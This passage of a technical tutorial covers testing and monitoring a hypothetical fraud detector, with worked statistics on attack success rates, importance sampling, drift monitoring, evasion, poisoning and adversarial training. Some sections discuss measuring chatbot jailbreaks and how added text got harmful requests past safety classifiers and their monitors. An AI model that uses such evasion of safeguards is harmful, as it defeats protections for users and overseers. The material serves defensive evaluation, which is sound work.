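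| 10% | 4,230 | 84.6% | 98.928% |
| 50% | 3,150 | 63% | 98.820% |
| All | 1,800 | 36% | 98.685% |

In the last row, the detector misses 3,200 frauds instead of 500, yet accuracy falls by only 0.27 percentage points. Frauds make up 0.5% of payments, so a 54-point fall in recall lowers accuracy by 0.005 × 54 = 0.27 points. Even a detector that missed every fraud would still be 98.505% accurate if it treated honest payments as before. The holiday season in the drift test lowered accuracy by almost one point, although the detector missed no additional frauds.

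The test measured the 60%, but it cannot measure the share of frauds that use such an agent, which is the first column of the table. That share depends on what the agent costs, who sells it and what easier options fraudsters have. The bank can instead calculate how large the share would have to be to matter. If it needs a recall of at least 80%, the formula gives a limit of about 19% of frauds. The bank's investigators may have an opinion on whether the share is likely to get that high, even if nobody can say whether it is 3% or 8%.

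The calculation also assumes that the number of frauds stays at 5,000 a month, but an attack that works may attract more thieves. If they add another 5,000 frauds a month, all using the agent, recall is 63%, the same as when half of the original frauds use it, but the detector misses 3,700 frauds a month instead of 1,850.

### Margins of error

In practice, the 60% would come from a sample. If the tester attacks 200 frauds that the detector had caught and 120 get through, the 95% margin of error is

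$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{200}}\approx 0.068$$

The interval therefore runs from about 53% to 67%. If every fraudster used the agent, recall would be between 30% and 42%. This range ignores the smaller uncertainty in the original 90%.

This calculation treats the 200 trials as independent. If they came from 20 stolen cards with ten payments each, and all the payments on a card passed or failed together, the tester would have only 20 independent results, and the margin would be about 21 points instead of 7.

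The interval also applies only to this one trained agent, and retraining it from a different random start might give 50% or 70%. McFadden and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their margins across repeated training runs. The margin for REPLICANT's attack on DRMD was 2.7 points.

Suppose instead that a tester attacks 300 frauds and none gets through. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% when p exceeds about 1%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 1%. For other numbers of trials, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

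The limit applies only to that attacker and to frauds like the 300 in the test. Even for the same attacker, a 1% success rate would let 45 of the 4,500 frauds through each month.

### Repeated tries and mistaken successes

Few attackers give up after one refusal. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With a 5% chance per try, 20 tries give a 64% chance of success. If the bank blocks the card after five refusals, the chance on that card is 23%.

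Tries on the same fraud are seldom independent, however. In each row below, the first try succeeds 5% of the time on average.

| How the tries are related | At least one success in 20 tries |
|---|---|
| Every try on every fraud has an independent 5% chance | 64% |
| Half the frauds have an independent 10% chance per try, the others none | 44% |
| 5% of frauds pass on every try, the others never | 5% |
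| The agent learns, and its chance rises by one percentage point after each refusal | 96% |

A tester therefore can't reliably predict the result of 20 tries from the success rate for one. The tester has to let the agent make all 20 and count the frauds that get through.

Research on jailbreaks, which are ways to get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse, shows how easily this goes wrong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one had a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, 392 independent responses give a 98% chance of at least one success.

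Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a model the same 160 requests without a jailbreak. They collected 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes responses vary more, and for 83% of the requests at least one response was judged a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, with about as many tries. The five-point gap means little because the two experiments used different systems to judge success, but a sophisticated attack should have to beat plain repetition.

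Another of their experiments resembles the first three rows of the table. The average chance of success per response stayed near 20% for most settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the model's answers more random, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small chance.

Errors in judging success also distort the rate. Suppose a judge, human or automatic, recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share u of the failures. If the true success rate is α, the tester will on average measure

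$$t\,\alpha+u\,(1-\alpha)$$

If a judge correctly counts 90% of successful attacks as successes but also counts 10% of failed attacks as successes, a true success rate of 5% is measured as 14%. Using the same judge for two systems does not make the comparison fair if the judge makes different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

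Chouldechova and colleagues also question what some studies counted as harm. One study reported success rates above 80% on ten requests about political activities that were supposed to break a company's rules. They thought only one of the ten clearly broke the rules. Reviewing a sample of successful payments by hand guards against the same mistake in a fraud test, as long as the sample covers each detector and each attack.

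None of this matters if the aim is only to find gaps. One confirmed success proves that a gap exists, whatever the denominator.

### Estimating ordinary failures with an agent

An attack success rate measures how often deliberate attempts to cause errors succeed. Under certain conditions, an adversarial agent can also help estimate how often a failure happens when nobody is trying to cause it.

Suppose the bank worries about honest travellers who have five payments refused in a row and lose the use of their card. It has a simulator that generates trips in the proportions found in its records, and this failure occurs on one trip in 100,000. The bank does not know that rate and wants to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%. For a rare failure with probability μ, the relative standard error after N random trips is about

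$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

so the bank needs around 100 failures, which takes about 10 million trips.

Importance sampling gets the same precision from fewer runs. An agent chooses purchases that make the failure more common, and the tester gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of trip x and q(x) its probability when the agent is choosing, the estimate is

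$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on trip } x_i]$$

Suppose the agent causes the failure on one trip in ten, and each of those trips is 10,000 times as likely with the agent as without it. Every failure then has a weight of 1/10,000. The relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\,N}}$$

which reaches 10% at N = 900. Those 900 trips produce about 90 failures with a total weight of 0.009, and 0.009/900 is 1 in 100,000. Without the weights, the bank would conclude that one traveller in ten loses the use of a card.

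The method works only under these conditions.

1. **The tester knows the ordinary probabilities.** The weights depend on P, so any error in the bank's picture of how people travel carries over into the estimate.
2. **The agent can still produce every failure that could ordinarily happen.** If the agent never buys train tickets, the estimate leaves out all failures that involve them.
3. **The weights do not vary too much.** The example gave every failure the same weight, which is close to ideal.
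4. **The tester uses the probabilities that applied when the agent made each choice.** If the agent keeps learning during the test, q changes from run to run.
5. **The simulated system fails when the real one would.** The weights correct for the agent's choices but not for mistakes in the simulator.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose half of the ordinary failures happen in a way that the agent makes common, while the other half remain as rare as before, at one trip in 200,000. In 900 trips, the chance of seeing one of these rare failures is under 0.5%. Although the estimates are right on average, more than 99% of such tests would therefore give about half the true rate. The rare test that included one would give a rate more than 100 times too high, because that single failure has a weight of about 1.

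Long sequences make the weights harder to control, since each weight is the product of one ratio for every choice in the sequence. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also note that methods which only search for failures tend to settle on one failure, which is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

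Because of the first condition, the method cannot forecast fraud. The bank can take P from its records for honest travellers because they do not plan their purchases around the detector. Fraudsters do plan around it, so the bank cannot forecast next month's recall by reweighting the agent's 60%.

### Crash rates for self-driving cars

Driving suits importance sampling better, because other drivers rarely try to make a self-driving car crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues used it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained an agent to control the cars around the one under test. Most of the traffic behaves as it does in recorded driving, but at selected moments the agent may make a chosen car do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Because the agent leaves the other choices alone, most of the ratios in each weight are equal or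 close to 1.

Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore trained only on moments when a crash was possible. In a preliminary exercise, where the agent's only goal was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The agent learned to cause crashes, while an agent trained on all the data did not.

When the goal was to estimate the crash rate, the agent was rewarded for low variance in the weighted estimate instead of for crashes. Training on data from the agent's own current policy produced estimates that were too low, even though crashes became more frequent, which looked like progress. Using data from a separate, fixed policy solved this problem.

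The basic experiment simulated 400 metres of driving on a two-lane highway. In ordinary traffic, a crash occurred in 1.58 of every 10 million runs. With the adversarial agent, a crash occurred in 0.321% of runs, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic. After the runs with the agent were weighted, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within their margins of error.

Feng and colleagues report that their method is 10³ to 10⁵ times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. Their own figures mostly support this.

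| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs with the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190,000,000 | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1,700,000 | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8,910,000 | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25,000,000 | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21,000,000 | 117 | 180,000 |

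The results for the 25 km trips fall slightly below the claimed range. Only the two track tests, in which a real car drove on an empty track and responded to simulated traffic, reach the upper end, and nobody drove the 25 million laps needed to check that comparison. The ratios are based on the number of test runs and exclude the effort of training the agent. The estimates are also less precise than in the bank example, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 30% of the estimate, or a relative standard error of about 18%.

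Several of the same researchers published a successor in October 2026. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* and give the results in *Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in two separate ways.

The first resembles a driving test, with 14 skills such as merging into a roundabout. The testers choose cases of varying difficulty for each skill, with more of the hard ones, and a single collision fails the skill. The system passed six of the 14. It hit the pedestrian in 78.8% of the cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk, and collided in 2.6% of unprotected left turns. Because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty, these percentages don't estimate how often such crashes would happen on real roads, and Liu and colleagues deliberately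 do not calculate a crash rate from this test. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, explains that predefined scenarios do not occur in the proportions found in real traffic.

The second test used importance sampling on about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban route. The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. To satisfy the first condition, Liu and colleagues adjusted how often simulated drivers made mistakes until the traffic matched real crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records.

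The laps also revealed a fault that no list of skills covered. If another car entered a small roundabout at a certain position, Autoware.Universe replanned its route and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

The estimate covers only the system's decisions. The researchers gave the system the exact positions of all other road users instead of making it recognise them with cameras, so recognition mistakes would add to the estimate. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) warns that a simulator can match overall crash statistics and still miss combinations that cause deaths on real roads, such as a slippery road with late braking and poor visibility.

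Estimating a known risk can also conflict with finding new ones. According to *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), importance sampling that relies heavily on known kinds of failure is poor at discovering others. A tester who wants to do both will probably need to reserve some tests for an unrestricted search.

### Laying out the results

A report on the invented fraud detector could look like this. The two additional attacks use the same 200 frauds as the agent.

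| Part | What the tester did | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Scored 100,000 labelled payments, 500 of them frauds | Recall 90% (±2.6 points), false alarms 1%, accuracy 98.955% | Future payments resemble these |
| Drift | Replayed last December | Recall 90%, false alarms 2%, accuracy 97.96% | Next December resembles the last one |
| Attack by the agent | Submitted each of 200 altered frauds once | 120 passed, or 60% (53–67%); recall under attack 36% | The attacker stays within the threat model |
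| Random changes | Submitted each fraud once with random allowed changes | 44 passed, or 22% (16–28%); recall under attack 70% | The attacker has no skill |
| White-box attack | Searched a copy of the detector, then submitted each fraud once | 170 passed, or 85% (80–90%); recall under attack 13.5% | The attacker knows the model |
| Scenario | Calculated recall if a tenth of frauds used the agent | Recall 84.6% | The tenth is a guess |
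| Production | Counted reviewed alerts and customer complaints from four months ago | Recall 93.75% | Customers reported every missed fraud |

Readers will want to compare the rows, and some of the obvious comparisons are invalid.

| Invalid comparison | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 98.955% falls to 36% under attack | The first figure covers all payments and the second only frauds. The valid comparison is recall of 90% with recall of 36%. |
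| December lowered accuracy by one point and the attack by 0.27, so December is the greater danger | Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed fraud as equally bad. |
| Production recall is above 90%, so the agent's 60% must be wrong | Few fraudsters may use such an agent yet, and the bank never learns of some missed frauds. |
| The agent succeeds on 60% of frauds, so the detector will miss at least 60% next month | This assumes that every fraudster uses the agent. |
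| A rival detector has an attack success rate of 40%, so it is safer | It may have caught fewer frauds to begin with or faced a weaker attack. |

Averaging the parts into one score has the same problem. The mean of 98.955% and 36% is about 67%, which is neither the detector's accuracy nor its recall under any conditions.

The two results also differ when the attacker may try more than once, because production recall counts payments while the test usually counts thefts. A thief whose first two payments fail and whose third succeeds adds two caught frauds and one missed fraud to the production records. If every thief did this, recall would be 67% even though every theft had succeeded. The bank should count by stolen card in both the test and production before comparing them.

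To compare two detectors, the tester should attack both with the same frauds, allow the same changes to those frauds and the same number of tries, and train a new agent against each detector. The report should give each detector's recall before and after the attack.

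## Telling an attack from drift in live data

An adversarial test measures what an attacker could do to a detector. Once the detector is live, the bank also needs to know whether anyone is attacking it. The bank may start to investigate because a drift monitor has raised an alarm, as might happen in December, because complaints are rising without an alarm, or because the number of alerts has fallen for no known reason.

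### An attack too small for the drift monitor

Suppose the invented bank sorts payments by score into ten bins, each holding 10% of a normal month's payments, and uses the PSI to compare later months with that one. All the alerts come from the top bin. Fraudsters then find a gap in the detector, and 500 frauds a month that would have been in the top bin fall into a lower one instead. These frauds go through, and recall drops from 90% to 80%.

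The 500 frauds are 0.05% of the month's 1,000,000 payments, so the top bin's share falls from 10% to 9.95% and the lower bin's share rises to 10.05%. The PSI is

$$(0.0995-0.1)\ln\frac{0.0995}{0.1}+(0.1005-0.1)\ln\frac{0.1005}{0.1}\approx 0.000005$$

The usual alarm level of 0.2 is 40,000 times higher, and even a cautious bank's alarm level of 0.1 would be 20,000 times higher. If all 5,000 frauds moved between the two bins, the PSI would still be only 0.0005. About 83,000 payments, almost 17 times the number of frauds, would have to move for the PSI to reach 0.2.

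Lowering the alarm level would not help, because two months of payments drawn from the same distribution still differ a little by chance. With ten bins and a million payments a month, the PSI between them averages about 0.000018, more than three times the effect of the attack.

Comparing smaller groups helps more. Suppose all 500 frauds involve one group of merchants with 10,000 payments a month, spread evenly over the bins. Within that group the PSI is 0.055, which is about 30 times what chance would produce but still below 0.2, so the bank would have to set a separate alarm level for groups of this size. If it monitored 1,000 groups and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would also get about ten false alarms a month.

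The number of alerts is a simpler sign. It falls from 14,450 to 13,950. Chance alone would not usually cause a drop that large, but a quiet week in the shops could.

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 590,540 real online payments from 182 days. The system combined signals from the model's scores, its features and its uncertainty. Adding noise to three of the features changed the combined reading noticeably in all five test months, but relabelling more and more frauds as honest without altering the features changed it in none of them, as in the earlier test on loan data.

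Neither result is strong evidence about real attacks. Relabelling is a poor imitation of real fraudsters, who change their payments, even if only a few. The perfect score on noisy features also overstates what an operator could achieve, because the study compared each month with a noise-free copy of the same month, which an operator doesn't have.

### Working out the cause

The bank should first rule out faulty data, such as the currency error in the drift tests. It should also score both months with the same version of the detector, because a new version changes the scores even if the payments stay the same.

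Next, it needs to find out whether the honest payments changed, the frauds changed, or both. It can use the labels that have arrived so far, as long as it allows each month the same time to collect them. If it has had ten days to collect December's labels, it should count only the November labels that arrived within ten days. Otherwise, December will seem to have less fraud. Solozobov warns that this kind of comparison assumes customers report fraud as quickly as before, and that frauds reported early may not be typical.

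In the holiday example, honest payments changed and the detector caught as many frauds as before, which suggests benign drift. An attack could still have happened in the same month, since a busy season makes one easier to hide. If only the frauds had changed, the bank would have more reason to suspect an attack, but a new gang with different habits would have the same effect even if it knew nothing about the detector.

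Timing can help to distinguish an attack from drift. Fraudsters who respond to the detector should change their behaviour after the bank updates it. Suppose the bank has made three updates, and each time fraud moved to a different kind of payment within a week. If such moves normally happen in one week out of four, the chance of seeing all three by coincidence is (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. However, banks often update a detector because fraud is already changing, so a move that follows an update may not be a response to it.

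An experiment gives stronger evidence. The bank could randomly assign cards to two versions of the detector and see whether fraudsters come to attempt different frauds against each. It has to count both the frauds that each version stopped and those it missed, because two versions let different frauds through even when fraudsters treat them alike. If the attempted frauds differ, the fraudsters are responding to the detector. If not, they may still be exploiting a gap that both versions share.

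The bank can also look for accounts that send series of nearly identical payments. A thief who searches for a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range might try $350 and be refused, succeed with $275, then be refused at $312 and $293. Honest customers and some shops' billing software also retry refused payments, but they usually repeat the same amount. If each amount depends on whether the previous payment was accepted, that is good evidence that someone is probing the detector. A customer who keeps lowering an amount to stay within a spending limit can look similar for two or three attempts.

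Finding no such series does little to rule out an attack. A gang can spread its trials over many cards, one or two on each, or practise on a surrogate model, as REPLICANT did.

### Checking a sample of accepted payments

None of these checks measures how many frauds get through, so the bank also needs to audit a random sample of accepted payments. An audit of 10,000 payments finds about ten frauds during the attack, compared with about five in an ordinary month. If the bank treats ten or more as a warning, it gets a false warning in about 3% of ordinary months but detects the attack only a little more than half the time.

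The bank can use the results of the adversarial test to choose which payments to audit. Suppose most of the test agent's successes came from a group of 10,000 payments a month, and the 500 frauds have moved into that group. An audit of 200 payments from the group would find about ten of the frauds. The bank should still take part of its sample from all accepted payments, because real fraudsters may have found a weakness that the agent missed.

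An audit can show that frauds are passing and roughly how many, whatever the drift monitor reads, but it cannot by itself show that anyone was deliberately evading the detector. If accepted frauds cluster just below the amount at which the detector starts refusing payments, thieves have probably worked out that limit. The cluster matters because accepted frauds would fall somewhere below the limit even if thieves didn't know it.

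Between audits, the bank can watch other signals that Solozobov lists, each with its own blind spot:

| Signal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Complaints, manual reviews and overturned decisions | They lag by days or weeks and also change with staffing and company policy |
| Disagreement between two models | Both models may have the same gap |
| Outside warnings, such as alerts from card networks | They are only approximate labels, and an attacker may learn to avoid them too |

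Solozobov did not test these signals and rated their usefulness by judgement. The study's practical advice does not depend on those ratings. It advises operators to check real labels at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence they can tolerate, because a change can leave no trace in any label-free signal.

### Attacks designed to avoid the monitor as well

The 500 frauds were such a small part of the traffic that the drift monitor missed them even though nobody was trying to avoid it. Where malicious inputs are more common, as in some collections of software, an attacker might have to avoid the monitor deliberately.

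Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, attacked a neural network that had been over 95% accurate on unaltered Windows programs. Their attacker knows the network and alters a program's features by gradient steps. To keep the altered program looking familiar, they add a penalty to the loss that the attacker minimises:

$$\ell(f(x'),\text{harmless})+\alpha\,R(x',x)$$

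The first term is small when the network classifies the altered program x′ as harmless. R measures how far x′ has moved from the original x, and α sets how much weight that distance gets. The table shows results for several choices of R. The PSI compares the network's scores for malware before and after the attack. The largest permitted change to each feature is measured in standard deviations.

| Penalty | Largest change | Malware classified as harmless | PSI |
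|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 3.10% | 0.0025 |
| Distance | 0.0005 | 3.09% | 0.0008 |
| None | 0.1 | 72.04% | 0.511 |
| Distance | 0.1 | 3.09% | 0.076 |
| MMD | 0.1 | 58.48% | 0.299 |
| MMD | 0.2 | 94.91% | 0.333 |

The distance penalty cut the PSI from 0.0025 to 0.0008, but only 3.1% of the malware got past the network in that attack. The network may have missed some of those programs even before they were altered, since Acharya and Zhang count every altered program it classifies as harmless and do not report how many it missed originally. In the settings they tabulate, every attack that got more than 20% of the malware through had a PSI above 0.2.

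The comparison covers only malicious programs, so it doesn't show that a successful attack will always be noticed. To make the comparison, an operator would already have to know which programs were malicious. In a month of the bank's data, honest customers' payments would hide the same change, as they did when all 5,000 frauds moved and the PSI was 0.0005. The attack also changed features directly, with no check that the altered programs would still run.

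A monitor that ranks individual inputs avoids this dilution. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier backed by a drift detector that sends the most unusual programs to a human analyst. In most experiments, the analyst could inspect 500 programs, so malware succeeded only if the classifier labeled it harmless and it looked less unusual than the 500th program on the analyst's list.

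The attacker knew a tenth of the training data, used it to build surrogate models, and looked for one change that would work on all malware. On a collection of Windows programs, the attacker could alter only 17 of 2,381 features, because changing the others might have broken the program. Against the classifier alone, the attack's success rate rose from 77.7% when a feature could change by a quarter of its range to 100% when it could change by three-quarters.

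With the drift detector CADE in place, larger changes to the malware could make the attack less successful. CADE measures how far a program is from the centre of each known class. A large change moved malware across the classifier's boundary but also far from every known class, so CADE flagged it for the analyst. Another drift detector, Transcendent, measures distance from the boundary between the classes instead. Malware that had moved far onto the harmless side could pass as a typical harmless program, so large changes sometimes helped the attacker. A tester who adds a drift detector should therefore attack it together with the classifier, and not assume that results for one type of detector hold for another.

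This experiment also allowed for a lot of manual review. The analyst could inspect about 8% of the month's 6,212 Windows programs. Inspecting the same share of the bank's payments would mean checking 80,000 a month, more than five times the number of alerts its investigators handle now.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) covers a different weakness, which comes from the periods that a monitor compares. Suppose a bank compares the last seven days with the seven days before, and a gang attacks every Saturday. The monitor may detect a change after the first attack. From the second Saturday on, both periods contain one attack, so comparing them no longer reveals the attacks.

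They prove this for streams that switch between two distributions, P and Q:

$$D_t=f(t)\,P+(1-f(t))\,Q$$

Here f(t) is the share of P at time t. A monitor that compares two neighbouring periods of length l misses the drift if f repeats every l. For a monitor that compares each period with a fixed reference to miss it, f must also have the same average as in the reference. A monitor whose reference keeps growing is harder to evade, because it can miss only changes that happen before the first comparison.

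In 500 simulated runs of each case, the results matched the theory with one exception. Combining monitors helps, because a stream goes undetected only if every monitor misses it. The bank in the example could also compare each day with the day before, which would detect the Saturday attacks if they were large enough. Hinder and colleagues also made use of the weakness in a water network, where comparing whole weeks hid the usual weekend changes in demand and made a leak easier to see.

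These streams evade the drift monitor but don't fool a classifier. To build one, an attacker would also need to control how the whole stream changes over time, which few fraudsters can do.

### Statistical detection of adversarial inputs

Researchers have also tried to detect attacks by testing whether the inputs themselves look unusual. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial inputs must come from a different distribution than the training data, since the model would otherwise classify them correctly. They used an MMD test on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. The test could distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones when given groups of 10 to 100 adversarial inputs.

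The argument has a gap, because models also make errors on ordinary inputs. The hypothetical detector misses 500 frauds a month without any attack, and a thief who copies one of them makes a payment that fits the old distribution. Only the number of such payments would be unusual. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that later work defeated their approach with attacks that take more computing, and that a test on groups of inputs cannot identify individual adversarial examples. To detect individual examples, they trained models with an extra class for adversarial inputs, and these models caught more than 80% of them on two of the three datasets.

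A group test also needs a group with enough adversarial inputs. If 500 of a million payments are adaptive frauds, a random batch of 50 payments contains an average of 0.025 frauds. The test is more useful once the bank has a suspicious set, such as all the payments from one device.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested scores as they arrived from four models that flag harmful requests to chatbots. Each test stream had 500 harmless requests followed by 300 from a different source. A monitor used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with earlier ones. In 86.8% of 800 runs, it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 requests after the change.

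This was an easy test, because the new requests were mostly harmful and replaced the harmless ones all at once. When Leong mixed altered requests into normal traffic, the KS monitor caught the change in at least 80% of streams only once those requests made up 20% of the traffic. In a simulation, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit, caught the change at 4%, after about 930 requests. The bank's 500 frauds make up 0.05% of its payments, a share 80 times smaller than that 4%. Varied but harmless traffic also raised the KS monitor's false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%.

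Successful evasion was even harder to detect. Leong gave one model's monitor 22 harmful requests with added text that had made the model classify them as safe. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. This is unsurprising because the monitor flags scores that differ from those of harmless requests, and the added text had made these requests' scores similar.

A second model can help if the attacker has not prepared for it. In a separate test, one such model flagged 37 of 49 harmful requests that had fooled the first. But an attacker with full access to two related models got a "safe" score from both in 11 of 20 cases. A second model also adds false alarms. The chatbot model that Leong considers the best value for this job wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless requests. At that rate, a second model at the bank would add about 7,000 false alarms a month, half the total number of alerts the bank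 gets now.

### The cost of each mistake

If the bank mistakes an attack for drift, it will probably retrain the detector on recent payments. Suppose the 500 frauds are in a group that also has 1,000 honest payments a month. If the bank retrains before customers report the frauds and labels unreported payments as honest, all 1,500 will be labeled honest, and the new detector will learn that this kind of payment is safe. If the bank also makes the attacked month its new reference for drift, its monitor will treat the attack as normal.

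An attacker can exploit retraining even when the labels are correct. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, the attacker adds an unusual pattern to harmless programs and uploads them to a shared collection. The drift detector selects them for retraining because they look new, and an analyst correctly labels them harmless. The retrained classifier associates the pattern with harmless programs, and the attacker adds it to malware. With each feature limited to a quarter of its range, adding 1,000 of these harmless programs raised the attacker's success rate against the classifier alone from 77.7% to 85.5%. The experiment assumed that all the programs added for retraining came from the attacker, which favours the attack. Adding more of these harmless programs sometimes made the attack less successful against the classifier and drift detector together.

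The opposite mistake, treating honest customers as attackers, blocks their cards. Suppose the bank has 400,000 active cards, thieves are probing the detector with 500 of them, and the bank blocks any card with a suspicious series of payments. If this rule catches 90% of the thieves' cards and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the others, it blocks 450 cards used by thieves and about 400 used only by honest customers. If it wrongly blocks one in 100 of the others, about nine in ten blocked cards are used only by honest customers.

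The bank can also mistake holiday drift for an attack. If it responds to the December alarm by making the detector stricter, it adds to the 19,900 false alarms the holiday has already caused. It may then retrain the model or add staff too late to help.

These consequences favour a response that does little harm if the bank is wrong. For example, the bank could ask cardholders to confirm suspicious payments in its app before it blocks any cards. Confirming takes an honest customer a few seconds and gives the bank a label the same day. The label is reliable unless the thief also controls the customer's phone.

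## Retraining and retesting after release

Same-day labels from cardholders would let the bank retrain its detector sooner, but the right training data depend on what went wrong. If customers have changed their habits, the bank needs recent payments with correct labels, and it can use active learning to choose which payments to label. If fraudsters have found a gap in the detector, the bank needs payments that exploit it, including some that no thief has tried yet, and it can use adversarial training to produce them.

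### Choosing cases to label and making new ones

In active learning, the model selects unlabelled cases, a person labels them, and the model retrains on the result. A common rule is to select the cases about which the model is least certain. If the detector gives a payment a probability of fraud p, its uncertainty is

$$u(x)=\min(p,\,1-p)$$

When active learning ranks payments by the detector's uncertainty, a payment with a fraud probability of 0.48 comes near the top of the list because the detector could easily have given the opposite answer. A payment with a probability of 0.03 comes near the bottom, even if a fraudster designed it to get that score. Active learning can therefore follow changes in customers' habits while missing a successful attack.

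Rivas and colleagues note that an overconfident model may also select too few cases for a useful update. In their contest over a network intrusion detector, the defending agent's average reward was 0.22 with active learning and 0.15 with training on randomly chosen examples. Because the difference was so small, they recommend random selection as a reasonable choice for an organisation in a hurry. A bank could label some payments chosen by each method, since a random sample might include frauds that the detector confidently passed.

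Adversarial training doesn't need investigators to label the altered cases, because a fraudulent case is still fraudulent after it is altered. The aim is to find the model with the lowest R_adv, the expected loss under the worst allowed inputs. Nobody can calculate that loss exactly for a large model, so the trainer uses the best available attacks to estimate it, and the result depends on how strong and varied those attacks are.

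McFadden and colleagues did this with REPLICANT, their agent for attacking Android malware detectors. They used the white-box version, since a defender has full access to its own model. They ran 15 rounds, each with three steps.

1. Train a new agent against the current detector.
2. Collect every altered app that got past the detector at any point in the agent's training.
3. Add those apps to the training data and retrain the detector.

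Apps collected throughout the agent's training are more varied than those collected only from the finished agent, which may have settled on one method. When the agent trained for the same amount each round, it produced far fewer new examples after five rounds, so the researchers doubled its training every five rounds.

### Three years of updates

The same researchers then tested how the two remedies work over time. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022 and evaluated them month by month to the end of 2024. Active learning added 400 newly labelled apps a month. The dataset averages about 4,700 apps a month, so an analyst would have to label roughly one in twelve.

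The table reports performance on unaltered apps as F1, which combines precision and recall. Each F1 score is an average over the months (the area under time), on a scale from 0 to 100. The attack success rates are also averages over time.

| Updates | Time-averaged F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning every month | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
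| Adversarial training before release | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training before release, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning with new adversarial inputs in each update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled F1 but did almost nothing to stop the attacks, and the agent could still beat the detectors 98% of the time. An operator who looked only at F1 would choose active learning alone and miss this weakness. Adversarial training stopped nearly all of the attacks but left the detectors almost as out of date as before.

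Hardening the detectors first and then updating them monthly worked less well than might be expected. The updates contained no adversarial inputs, and attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. For the last row, the researchers ran one round of adversarial training on each month's newly collected malware and added the resulting apps to the update. Attack success then stayed below 1%, and F1 showed no statistically significant difference from active learning alone.

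But the attackers in this experiment learned their policies during the detectors' original training period and never retrained against an updated detector. An attacker that could retrain would do at least as well, because it could keep its old policy if it found nothing better. The high success rates are therefore more convincing than the low ones. The 0.6% rate shows only that an old attack stopped working on the updated detectors, and a new agent trained against them might do much better.

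Other results suggest that it would. In the contest run by Rivas and colleagues, where the attacker did retrain, the defender's updates restored only part of the lost accuracy on one dataset and none on the other. When McFadden and colleagues attacked their hardened detectors in a separate white-box test, the agent succeeded 9.9% of the time. That test covered a different period, so the gap between 9.9% and 0.1% does not measure the benefit of retraining the attacker, but it is a reason not to rely on the 0.1% figure.

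### What hardening costs and which attacks it misses

Adversarial training at first lowered the detectors' performance, with average F1 across seven types falling from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month. The drop varied widely. F1 fell from 83.3 to 81.8 for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and from 78.7 to 60.8 for a linear model called SecSVM. But over the full period, average F1 rose slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5, with gains for four of the seven types. Training on the altered apps may have helped these detectors recognize some of the new malware.

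Whether such a cost is worth paying depends on how common the attack is. Suppose hardening lowers the invented fraud detector's ordinary recall from 90% to 88%, raises its recall under attack from 36% to 80%, and raises its false alarm rate from 1% to 1.3%. If a share a of frauds use the agent, the two recall figures are

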